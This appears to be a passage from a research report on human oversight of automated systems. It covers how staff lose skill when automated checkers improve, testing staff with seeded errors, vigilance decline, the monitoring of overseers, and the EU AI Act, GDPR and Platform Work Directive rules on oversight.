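If a person and a checker supply independent evidence, the square of their joint d′ is the sum of the squares of their individual d′ values. For example, staff with a d′ of 1.645 and a checker with a d′ of 2.5 have a joint d′ of √(2.71 + 6.25) = 2.993, enough to catch 91% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. Gan and Gan measure skill in units of squared d′, after subtracting what an untrained person could do.

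### Why a better checker can leave less skill

In the model, the skill staff have in the next period is the skill they keep from this one plus what they gain from practice and training. Both cost money, partly because people work more slowly by hand. The employer chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises the total cost of maintaining skill and of missed errors.

A better checker reduces the benefit of human skill on days when the checker works. The table applies the model's formula to staff who improve from one unit of skill to two, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

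| Checker | Errors caught with one unit of skill | Errors caught with two units | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 44% | 14 |
| Weakest in the simulation | 59% | 68% | 9 |
| Strongest in the simulation | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.2 |

An employer with the strongest automated checker gains almost nothing from staff who can catch errors themselves until the checker fails. If failures are rare, training staff less can be rational even for an employer that foresees the loss of skill and pays for all the harm from missed errors.

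Gan and Gan simulated three employers who differed only in the quality of their checker. Each checker failed after working normally for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with the checker | Errors caught when it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
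| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These results come from a model that uses invented values for costs, failures and loss of skill. They show that sensible decisions could leave staff unprepared, but not that any real workforce has lost this much ability. The gap narrows after a failure because the employer starts rebuilding skill at once.

Over a long run of working and failed periods, the employer with the strongest of the three checkers still misses the fewest errors, 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the employer with the weakest. During failures alone, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the employer with the weakest. A parcel company might reasonably care only about the average, since it can redeliver a misrouted parcel. A hospital may want a minimum standard that holds even during failures. In the simulation, requiring staff always to be able to catch half of errors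 unaided added about 15% to costs with the strongest checker and nothing with the other two.

Employers who don't bear all the harm from errors keep less skill among their staff. With the middle checker, staff whose employer bore only 30% of the harm caught 23% of errors when the checker failed, instead of 50%. Health insurers may be in a similar position when they review refusals.

### Skill that lasts until training takes effect

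If an employer retrains staff after the checker fails, staff will continue to lose skill until the training takes effect. They therefore need more skill than the work requires when retraining begins.

Suppose the work requires a skill level of 1, staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to take effect. Staff who start at 1 fall to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729, so they are below the requirement in three of the four periods. To still have 1 in the fourth period, they must start with 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.372. In general, the starting skill level must be at least *K* / *q*^(*L* − 1), where *K* is the required skill level, *q* is the share of skill staff keep each period, and *L* is the number of periods before training takes effect.

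The same arithmetic applies to detection rates. If staff can catch 90% of errors on the day the checker fails, they will catch about 81% by the fourth period. They would have to start at about 96% to stay above 90% throughout.

The employer needs less in reserve if trainees are already due to qualify or outside experts can arrive sooner. The calculation does not include the practice staff may regain by checking cases by hand during the failure.

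An employer without enough skilled staff can ask the staff it has to flag more cases. In the simulation, when the strongest checker failed, the staff working with it detected 50.6% of errors at a 20% false-alarm rate, up from 21.5% at a 5% rate. This works if someone has time to deal with the extra false alarms, or if the flagged cases can safely wait.

### When the result fails

The prediction that a better checker leads to less skill holds only if people and checkers do overlapping work. Some tools make experts more valuable, for example by producing detailed results that only an expert can interpret, and an employer with such a tool would have reason to train more. The prediction also requires that people's skill be useful while the checker is working. If skill mattered only when the checker failed, improving the checker would not by itself make that skill less valuable.

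Very strict limits on false alarms can also reverse the result. In the model, the result always holds when the false-alarm rate is above 2.28%. With a stricter limit, staff and a weak checker may together catch so few errors that better evidence from either makes the other more useful. Even then, the result holds if the checker and an untrained person would together catch at least half of the errors.

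Gan and Gan also assume that everyone knows when the checker has failed, and that errors are equally common whether or not it is working. Either assumption could be wrong, because a checker can fail silently, and a software update could disable it and introduce new errors when staff are least able to catch them.

The size of the problem depends on how fast skill fades, which is an assumption in the model. If the Norwegian and Japanese studies of endoscopists are a better guide than the Polish one, experienced doctors may lose little skill, and their employers would need only a small reserve.

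### Testing people with the system off

The test should give staff only the information they would have without the system. For example, a contact centre might test whether agents can spot a wrong refund decision when the chatbot is down but the customer's account still loads. If the same failure would also take the refund policy offline, agents should take the test without the policy too.

Natural errors may be too rare for a test, so employers can plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among cases that someone has already verified. Planting them in copies of finished cases is safest, because no patient or customer can then receive a wrong decision. A robotaxi company could show its remote assistants recorded scenes without the car's question and see which hazards they notice. The results apply only to the kinds of error the employer plants, so an agent who spots wrong refund amounts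 may still overlook invented warranty terms.

The test also needs many correct cases. A reviewer with a 5% false-alarm rate makes only about five false alarms in 100 correct cases, and chance could easily make it three or eight. For staff who catch half of errors, the table gives the standard error of d′, a measure of how far chance could move the result. The first two rows come from Gan and Gan, and the third uses the same formula.

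| Wrong cases | Correct cases | Standard error of d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.22 |

Adding 300 correct cases improves this test more than adding 300 wrong ones. With 100 correct and 100 wrong cases, the staff's true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, at 95% confidence. An employer can use such a test to tell that a team is far below a 90% target, but not that it has slipped slightly since last month. To detect a gradual decline, the employer would have to combine results from many people or leave longer between tests.

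Gan and Gan recommend testing the staff alone, the checker alone and both together on comparable new cases. In the earlier example, the staff's d′ was 1.645 and the checker's was 2.5, so together they should reach 2.993 and catch 91% of errors. If they catch only 80%, the same as the checker alone, the staff are adding nothing. The staff may be deferring to the checker, or their evidence may overlap with the checker's. A checker that gives only a pass or fail could also cause part of the shortfall, because staff can't see how certain each result is.

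Repeating the checker's own test on recent cases can reveal a failure that nobody has noticed. To estimate how fast staff lose their skill, an employer can test them without the system again and record how much they practised between tests.

### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports have used seeded errors for years. Screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons and bombs, which they almost never find in real luggage. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener suspects a threat, she presses a button, and the software immediately tells her whether it was a fake. If it was, she looks at the bag again without it. A message also appears when she misses a fake (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

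In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. To find out how many fake threats a screener must see before her score distinguishes her from her colleagues, they measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but they recommend at least 0.8 if a low score means compulsory retraining.

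| Period | Fakes needed for a reliability of 0.7 | For 0.8 | For 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 93 | 159 | 357 |
| Last six months | 189 | 324 | 728 |

Fakes appeared in 2.9% of images, so a screener had to look at about 3,400 bags to see 100 fakes. Someone who handles a few cases a day would take years to get through 3,400, so her employer would do better to use a separate test.

The number needed doubled because screeners' scores rose and bunched near the top. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the stored images. The airport replaced at least 10% of these images each year. An employer who reuses the same seeded errors could likewise mistake staff's familiarity with those errors for skill.

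Scores on the fakes predicted performance with real objects. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through security, and screeners found 79% of the items in the tests that Buser and colleagues analysed. A screener whose score on the fakes was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the smuggled items, so someone who scores 90% on the fakes would not necessarily find 90% of real threats. Some fakes also look artificial, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this could undermine the method.

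The airport could not calculate d′ because it had no usable count of false alarms. Its system recorded only how many bags screeners rejected in total, and many of those contained large bottles of liquid or other items that broke the rules. Showing screeners prepared images of whole bags with no threat in them would solve this.

Most employers in this field would need to do more than copy the airport method. The X-ray machines in the study did not detect explosives automatically, so the screeners normally worked unaided. An endoscopy clinic that seeded errors while its detection software was running would measure doctors and software together. It would need separate sessions with the software off to measure the doctors alone.

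### Rules that require regular practice

In the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, *Subpart F—Licenses* sets a minimum amount of recent practice for reactor operators, and *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* sets one for airline pilots.

| | Reactor operators | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter | Three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days |
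| Return after falling short | 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant | Three supervised take-offs and landings, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure |
| Use of a simulator | For emergency practice and operating tests, but not for the minimum shifts | For the minimum practice and for the return |

Reactor operators must also pass an operating test every year. Each year they practise responding to specified emergencies, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power. They use a simulator if they can't practise on the plant itself.

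Neither minimum guarantees much practice without automation. An operator could spend all seven shifts watching a plant run automatically. The rule for smaller airlines, eCFR's *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications*, requires the pilot to have been the "sole manipulator of the flight controls", but the rule for large airlines has no such wording. Three landings also give a pilot little practice at noticing that an instrument has failed. Reactor operators get some of this kind of practice from the annual test and emergency drills.

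Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew an approach by hand. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so. An employer who encourages unaided work without recording it would also struggle to determine how often staff do it.

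Gan and Gan suggest that other organisations combine a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test and a supervised return for anyone who falls short. They would base the minimum on the detection rate the work requires rather than on hours, so two reviewers might need different amounts of practice to meet the same standard.

### Scheduled work without the system

In medicine, the clearest version of such a rule is a proposal by doctors in London and flight-safety experts at Lufthansa, described in Ophthalmology Times' *Using medical AI as ‘autopilot’ risks deskilling of clinicians* (2026). They want hospitals to measure how doctors perform without AI, require a minimum of unaided practice and rehearse AI failures in simulators. They also suggest unannounced breaks from AI to see whether doctors can work safely without it. Their article argues for these measures but doesn't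 test them.

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, a US hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. This checks the tool but does not set a minimum amount of practice. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, also a US hospital group, is still asking which skills doctors need to keep. "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," he told a conference, as Tanner reports.

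Published evaluations of a minimum-practice rule in hospitals, and figures for its cost, are hard to find. The colonoscopy studies offer only indirect evidence. Both the Polish and the Japanese doctors kept working part of the time without the software, but only the Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell. Regular unaided work may therefore not be enough to maintain skill, which is a reason to measure unaided performance as well.

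The extra time needed for unaided work is easier to estimate. Suppose a contact-centre agent decides 30 refunds a day, taking two minutes on each with the system's draft and six without it. If she does three of the 30 unaided, she needs 12 extra minutes, or 2.5% of an eight-hour day. The company can run the system in the background and compare its answer with hers before the customer gets a reply. This would catch some of her mistakes and give her feedback, but it would not reveal errors that she and the system both made.

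Unannounced breaks from the system are riskier than scheduled sessions because they can come when staff are busy or a case is urgent. They are also more like a real failure because staff can't prepare for them. A hospital could get some of the same information by holding a surprise session in a simulator.

Staff who have kept their skills may still lack the time to work without the system. If a breast-screening clinic employed only enough radiologists to read mammograms with AI support and the software failed, it would have to find more readers, postpone appointments or delay results.

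## What is the work of overseeing like, and how are overseers monitored?

Finding errors takes sustained attention as well as skill, sometimes through hours when the system makes none. In experiments, people notice less the longer they keep watch. In interviews, overseers complain about repetition, tiredness and not knowing whether their corrections mattered. Many employers also monitor their staff closely, and they can measure the speed of reviews much more easily than their quality.

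### Attention during a long watch

According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had volunteers watch a pointer move round a clock face in regular steps and report the occasional double step. The test lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people could not complete it without mistakes.

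Detection dropped after the first half hour, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to pay special attention had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes also reduced the decline markedly.

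A watcher may detect fewer signals for several reasons. In signal detection theory, described in the previous section, her d′ may fall, so that she is less able to tell a signal from everything else. Or her d′ may stay the same while her cut-off rises, so that she reports only what she is surer of. *Beyond detection rate* argues that researchers who count only detections can't separate these causes. The watcher may also stop looking for a while. If she is daydreaming, she raises no alarms, true or false, and in the results this looks like a mixture of lower d′ and a higher cut-off.

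Researchers have changed their minds about which cause matters most. Most studies from the 1960s and 1970s found that people became more cautious over time. A review in the late 1970s concluded that d′ fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard they remembered. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that d′ fell in a much wider range of tasks, by an average of 0.71 standardised units. Klein and Feltmate report that other researchers have since challenged this result. Many of the experiments produced very few false alarms, which makes d′ hard to estimate, and lapses of attention could explain part of the fall.

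Psychologists also disagree about why attention fades. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes one group of theories, in which watching is demanding and uses up mental resources. A rival view is that watching is so undemanding that the mind wanders. Rest would help under the first theory, and a more varied task under the second.

Most of the experiments used brief signals that the watcher had only one chance to notice, so the research applies better to some overseers than to others. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection did not decline when the signal stayed in view. An endoscopist may not get a second look at a growth she misses, because the video moves on, whereas someone reading a transcript can pause without missing anything. The reader may still get bored and careless, but the clock experiments are weak evidence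 of how much.

### Why people miss rare errors more often

In a 1960s experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and reported any row in which one disc was slightly larger. Between 2% and 36% of rows had a larger disc. When larger discs were rarer, people detected a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms, which is what a higher cut-off for reporting a row would produce.

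Raising the cut-off makes sense when errors are rare. For example, suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2 and wants to minimise the total number of missed errors and false alarms. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, her best cut-off is d′/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/d′ standard deviations above the average for correct outputs.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors she catches | Correct outputs she flags |
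|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

The overseer's skill is the same in every row. When only 1% of outputs are wrong, she makes the fewest mistakes by flagging almost no outputs, but then misses nine out of ten errors. This is a poor result if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, as it does in cancer screening. To catch more errors, she has to accept far more false alarms than her experience of the system would suggest.

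People may also adjust to what they have just seen. In the *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) experiment, people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained defects that caused no visible failure. Participants fixed such a defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident, and stayed confident after seeing the results of the previous round. Mackworth's volunteers did better with feedback, so its effect may depend on the task or on how soon it arrives.

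### Three months of reading chats

Eight tutors reviewed an AI learning assistant's chats with 159 students. In a workshop after twelve weeks, all eight described the work as repetitive, and one compared it to a chore. They also brought up the reviewing less and less in their weekly meetings as the term went on.

The tutors could choose which conversations to read and how to judge them, and they rated the workload as manageable. But one said the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". This tutor had taken the job to help students and couldn't see that reading logs helped anyone. Several tutors felt cut off from the students whose conversations they read.

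The tutors were also unsure what counted as a mistake. One noticed having criticised something in one chat and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no screen design can fix this, because someone in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave.

In the ninth week, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them, share them with one another and send messages to students. Tutors also began receiving comments on their own feedback. The researchers made their only update to the assistant at the same time.

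The changes helped in part. Tutors liked the filter, which let them pick more interesting chats, and said sharing gave them a sense of community. Their ratings of how competent they felt rose in all but one case. But they still doubted that their feedback made a difference, and all but one rated the work as equally or less sociable than before. Faas and colleagues suggest that sharing chats may have made tutors notice how little contact the task otherwise involved.

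In the study, eight computing students at one university used the new interface for about three weeks, with no comparison group. Reviewing was also a small part of their job. A contact-centre worker who reads transcripts all day might find it far more tedious, or easier because the company has written rules about what a good answer is. The study is better evidence of what can go wrong with such work than of how often it does.

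### Supervising a car that drives itself

Safety drivers have a more dangerous job, and they describe it differently. In 2022, researchers interviewed 26 of them, from eight self-driving car companies in China, and 24 said supervising the car took much more attention than driving it themselves. Few had noticed their attention fading, and some said they became more tense the longer they drove.

This seems to conflict with the vigilance experiments and with the crash in Tempe, where the driver was watching a phone. Working conditions may explain some of the difference, because these drivers usually drove for no more than an hour at a time, on busy city streets where something was always happening, and a mistake could have injured them. But people don't always notice their own lapses, and admitting to one could have put a driver's job at risk. The interviews are therefore good evidence that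 the work is tiring, but weaker evidence that the drivers stayed alert.

Software updates made the work harder. After each one, drivers had to relearn what the car could and couldn't handle. Engineers often gave them only a rough idea of what had changed, so the drivers found out the rest on public roads.

Like the tutors, the drivers cared about what happened to their reports. They were pleased when engineers fixed a fault they had reported, and felt ignored when the car made the same mistake at the same junction weeks later. Some also worried that they were learning nothing that would help them find another job.

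### What employers record

Employers can watch overseers in several ways, many of which they also use for other staff.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | How long the worker had the case open | Whether she checked anything |
| Agreement rate | The share of the system's outputs she accepted | Whether those outputs were right |
| Task timer in a warehouse | The time between one barcode scan and the next | Work without scans, and delays that weren't her fault |
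| Camera in a delivery van | The road and the driver, with software flagging events such as hard braking | Why the driver braked |
| Automated call scoring | The words or tone of every call | Whether the advice was correct |

An agreement rate is especially easy to misread. If a system is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 98% of the time, while a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will agree 100% of the time.

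The best figures on how common such tools are come from an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The survey covers algorithmic management, which the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines as the use of software to fully or partly automate managers' tasks. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan.

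The definition doesn't require AI and includes software that only draws up a work schedule, so the figures for particular uses are more informative. In the four European countries, the OECD found that 67% of firms had tools to monitor workers and 35% had tools to evaluate them, compared with 32% and 11% in Japan. Across all six countries, 14% used software to penalise poor work and 23% to reward good work. The survey did not separate out people who oversee automated decisions, so it can't show whether their employers monitor them more closely than other staff.

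### What the warehouse timers do

Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, studied timers from the workers' side. They interviewed 16 people who worked in Amazon warehouses across 12 US states, and followed three online worker forums between 2020 and 2022. Most of the 16 picked, packed or shelved goods and did not oversee anything, but their accounts show how people respond when software times them.

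A worker's scanner records the time between scans, and software turns this into an hourly rate. Workers on the forums said that a new picker had to pick more than 200 items an hour, and 420 in the busiest season. One interviewee said that even 99.6% of the target counted as underperforming unless the manager accepted an excuse. A gap of more than three to five minutes appears as "time off task", which the worker has to explain. Another interviewee said that more than two hours of time off task meant instant dismissal.

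The manager who hears the explanation is an overseer in the sense used here. The software has recorded a worker as idle, and the manager decides whether that is true. It often isn't, because scanners log people out and conveyor belts stop, but the manager may have only the worker's word to check the record against. Workers said it helped to be on good terms with the manager. When the system recorded an hour of one worker's work as a break, the manager believed the worker because they were on good terms. The worker thought the manager would not have believed others.

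Managers have targets too, and one worker said that some managers recoded hours in the system so that low productivity would not count against them. If so, the people reviewing the software's records had an interest in what those records showed.

Workers also found ways to satisfy the timer without following the procedure. They are supposed to shelve copies of a book one at a time, scanning the copy, putting it on the shelf and then scanning the shelf. One man with ten copies instead scanned the same copy and the shelf ten times, then put all ten down in a pile. The system recorded ten very fast placements. If he miscounted, the stock record would be wrong without triggering an alert. A picker printed copies of the barcodes she needed and scanned them where she stood instead of walking to each shelf.

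Cheon and Erickson compare these tricks to the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy described in a factory, where beating the quota made dull work bearable and served the employer. Most of the tricks keep the recorded rate high, so managers have little reason to stop them. The company may lose some accuracy as a result, though the interviews can't show how much.

The researchers had no access to the warehouses and did not compare the interviewees' accounts with Amazon's records. They found the interviewees on forums where workers often discuss problems, so people with complaints may be overrepresented. Amazon may have changed its rules since.

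### How a target turns review into approval

A speed target can make careful review impossible, even if nobody tells the reviewer to approve decisions. In another invented example, a proper check of a refund decision takes three minutes and a glance takes 20 seconds. The table shows how many decisions a reviewer can check properly if she glances at the rest.

| Decisions she must review per hour | Share she can check properly |
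|---|---|
| 20 | 100% |
| 30 | 63% |
| 60 | 25% |
| 120 | 6% |
| 180 | None |

When the overseer's target doubles from 30 to 60 decisions an hour, she can check 15 of them instead of 19, and the number she only glances at rises from 11 to 45. If approving a decision takes one click but overriding it requires a written reason, each override also leaves her less time for the next check.

In a small experiment, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred strategies such as focusing on borderline marks or on the system's known weaknesses. Overseers who are short of time can therefore do better than glancing at everything if they know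 where errors are likely and are allowed to choose what to skip.

A penalty for disagreeing works differently, because it changes what a reviewer does with cases she has already checked. Take again the reviewer with a d′ of 2, with 10% of outputs wrong. Without a penalty, she overrides an output when she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. Suppose every override brings a penalty, such as a worse score or an awkward talk with her manager, even if she was right. If the penalty is *k* times as bad for her as making a mistake, she does best to override only when the chance that the output is wrong is above (1 + *k*)/2.

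| Cost of an override, compared with a mistake | How sure she has to be | Errors she catches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 46% |
| Half as bad | 75% | 26% |
| 0.8 times as bad | 90% | 12% |
| Equally bad | She never overrides | None |

In the last row, she might read every case with care and still approve them all. Her employer would see a perfect agreement rate.

The Chinese safety drivers gave the clearest account of employers influencing how readily people step in. Some said their company wanted them to take over less quickly, so that engineers could see how the car would react. Others said their manager told them to take over at the slightest doubt. Most said they followed such instructions when the risk was low but ignored them and grabbed the wheel in an emergency. This evidence is the drivers' own testimony rather than a measurement of their behaviour, and few reviewers of refunds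 or insurance claims have such a strong personal reason to disobey.

Targets could plausibly affect how office reviewers work, but the evidence that they do is mostly allegation. The very short review times reported at Cigna would fit the first table, but they don't prove that a target caused them, and Cigna disputes the account. The reported pressure on naviHealth's staff would fit the second table, but UnitedHealth denies that the software's predictions decided coverage. The warehouse interviews show people changing how they work in response to a timer, but they were moving goods, not reviewing decisions. None of this evidence compares similar reviewers with and without a target.

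### The employers' case for monitoring

Employers give three main reasons for monitoring: safety, consistency and fair evaluation. The safety argument is strong where an overseer's lapse could kill someone. Before the Tempe crash, a camera that detected the driver looking down could have sounded an alarm. Workers sometimes welcome monitoring for their own protection. Cheon and Erickson cite research in which women doing gig work felt safer because they were monitored.

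Sensors meant to measure attention itself need more caution. In *Looks Fine to Me*, physiological signals varied too much between people to be of much use as a general sign of whether someone was overseeing well. People who found a defect tended to spend longer on the task and to pause more without typing. An employer could easily record this behaviour, but if it became a target, staff could learn to wait before clicking.

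The evidence on consistency and fairness comes largely from managers. In the OECD survey, 60% said that algorithmic management had improved their decisions, mainly because they had more information and could decide faster. American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. Nearly two-thirds of managers who used the tools had at least one concern. The most common was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28%), followed by being unable to follow the software's reasoning and poor protection of workers' health (27% each). These are managers' opinions of their own decisions, and the survey did not measure whether the decisions were better or whether fewer people got hurt.

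A timer can be fairer than a supervisor with favourites, since it applies the same rule to everyone. But warehouse workers objected that the rule made too little allowance for a heavy item or a broken conveyor. A timer would similarly make too little allowance for a reviewer whose cases are harder than her colleagues'. Tests with seeded errors, described in the previous section, are also a form of monitoring, but they would allow a fairer comparison because every reviewer could get the same cases.

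## What does the law require, and who is blamed when oversight fails?

Most laws on human oversight cover who must be able to intervene and what authority that person needs, but few set a standard for how many errors the person must catch. The European Union has the most detailed rules, while the United States relies largely on state laws about particular decisions. When a wrong output gets through and harms someone, courts, regulators and employers have to divide the blame among the overseer, the overseer's employer and the company that made the system.

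### The EU AI Act

The main oversight duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also help them remain aware of automation bias.

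Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. It must assign oversight to people who have the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears dangerous, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers before introducing a high-risk system at their workplace. A deployer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

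Some of these duties address problems that an inspector could find, such as managers punishing overseers for disagreeing with a system, which leaves the overseers with little real authority. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker protection. In the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, clinicians followed wrong advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable.

The Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent. It sets no minimum amount of unaided practice and requires no test with the system switched off, whereas American rules make pilots and reactor operators practise regularly. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from the World Economic Forum, argues that the Act assumes a stable relationship between what people and machines can do. On that view, an employer could comply on the day it trains its staff and have incompetent overseers three years later.

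Article 26 can be read more strictly, as requiring overseers to keep the necessary competence, so an employer whose staff had lost it would arguably be in breach. But because no test is required, the employer and the regulator might not discover the loss until something goes wrong.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes matching shoppers' faces to a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

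These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them by 16 months to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and by a year to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act also exempts most systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly.

### Uses that are not high-risk

The Act's categories don't always match how much harm an error could do. The table applies the Act's original categories to some of the uses from earlier sections.

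| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marking growths during a colonoscopy | Yes | The software is a medical device that needs outside certification |
| Assessing emergency calls | Yes | The Act lists this use |
| Drafting medical notes | Usually not | It would be only if the product were a medical device needing outside certification |
| Setting the price of health insurance | Yes | The Act lists this use |
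| Refusing a claim on a private health policy | Not listed | The insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing |
| Scoring warehouse workers' performance | Yes | The Act lists this use |
| Sorting parcels or planning delivery routes | No | The Act does not list these uses |
| Driving a car | Separate rules | Vehicle law applies instead of Articles 14 and 26 |
| Answering customers or deciding refunds | No | A chatbot must only make clear that it is a machine |
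| Matching shoppers' faces to a watchlist | Yes | The Act lists remote biometric identification |

In a warehouse, the Act therefore regulates the software that times a worker but not the software that decides where parcels go. This makes sense if the main aim is to protect people's rights, since a misrouted parcel rarely does anyone serious harm. The Act's treatment of medical notes and insurance claims is harder to explain this way, because an invented diagnosis can affect a patient's treatment for years and a wrongly refused claim can leave her without care.

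A listed use can also be exempt from the duties if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people. This gives employers some reason to describe a system as a mere aid to a human decision. That description has already been an issue in European data protection law.

### When has a person really decided?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

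The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation can say that a human decided if one employee clicks "approve". Two sets of rulings in 2023 made this loophole harder to use.

In the first case, a lender refused a woman in Germany a loan after SCHUFA, a credit bureau, supplied a low score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, Article 22 would have left a gap in which the lender could say that its employee had decided, SCHUFA could say that it had only calculated the score, and the applicant could not find out from either how it had done so.

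Under the ruling, scores used outside credit may also count as decisions if staff generally follow them, such as a risk score that determines which patients get extra care or a fraud score that determines which customers lose their accounts. But the Court did not say what percentage of scores staff must follow to draw "strongly" on them. An agreement rate would be poor evidence, because even a perfect reviewer would almost always agree with an accurate system. A court would also have to consider what the reviewer examined before agreeing.

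The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked at that evidence on 4 April 2023, in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. In 2021, a lower court had accepted the company's statement that employees on its risk team had reviewed the cases, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the reviewers had the knowledge to assess the cases or had influenced the result. It regarded their part as little more than symbolic. In the Ola case, the court applied Article 22 to profiles and scores that affected drivers' work.

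These rulings require the company to prove that its review was real. A log that records only the reviewer's click is weak evidence, but the company can prove its case with records of who the reviewer was, what training they had, what they looked at and whether they heard from the person affected.

*TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection watchdog for the EU's own institutions, reaches a similar conclusion but does not offer a legal interpretation. It recommends that organisations presume a process is automated when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and arrange their oversight accordingly. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to predict which suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but often followed the tool.

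### A right to reasons for drivers and couriers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 avoids much of the argument about "solely" because most of its duties apply to decisions that software either makes or supports. It covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as ride-hailing drivers and food couriers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and provide a contact person who can discuss it. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate the worker.

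Platforms must also evaluate the software's effects on workers at least every two years and have enough overseers with the competence, training and authority to override it. The law protects these overseers from dismissal or other punishment for doing this job. This matters because a reviewer who is penalized for each override will let more errors through, as the calculations in the previous section showed. Article 26 of the AI Act contains no equivalent protection.

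The directive doesn't cover most of the overseers in this field. A contact-centre employee who overrides a refund decision has whatever protection ordinary employment law gives her.

### American laws on particular decisions

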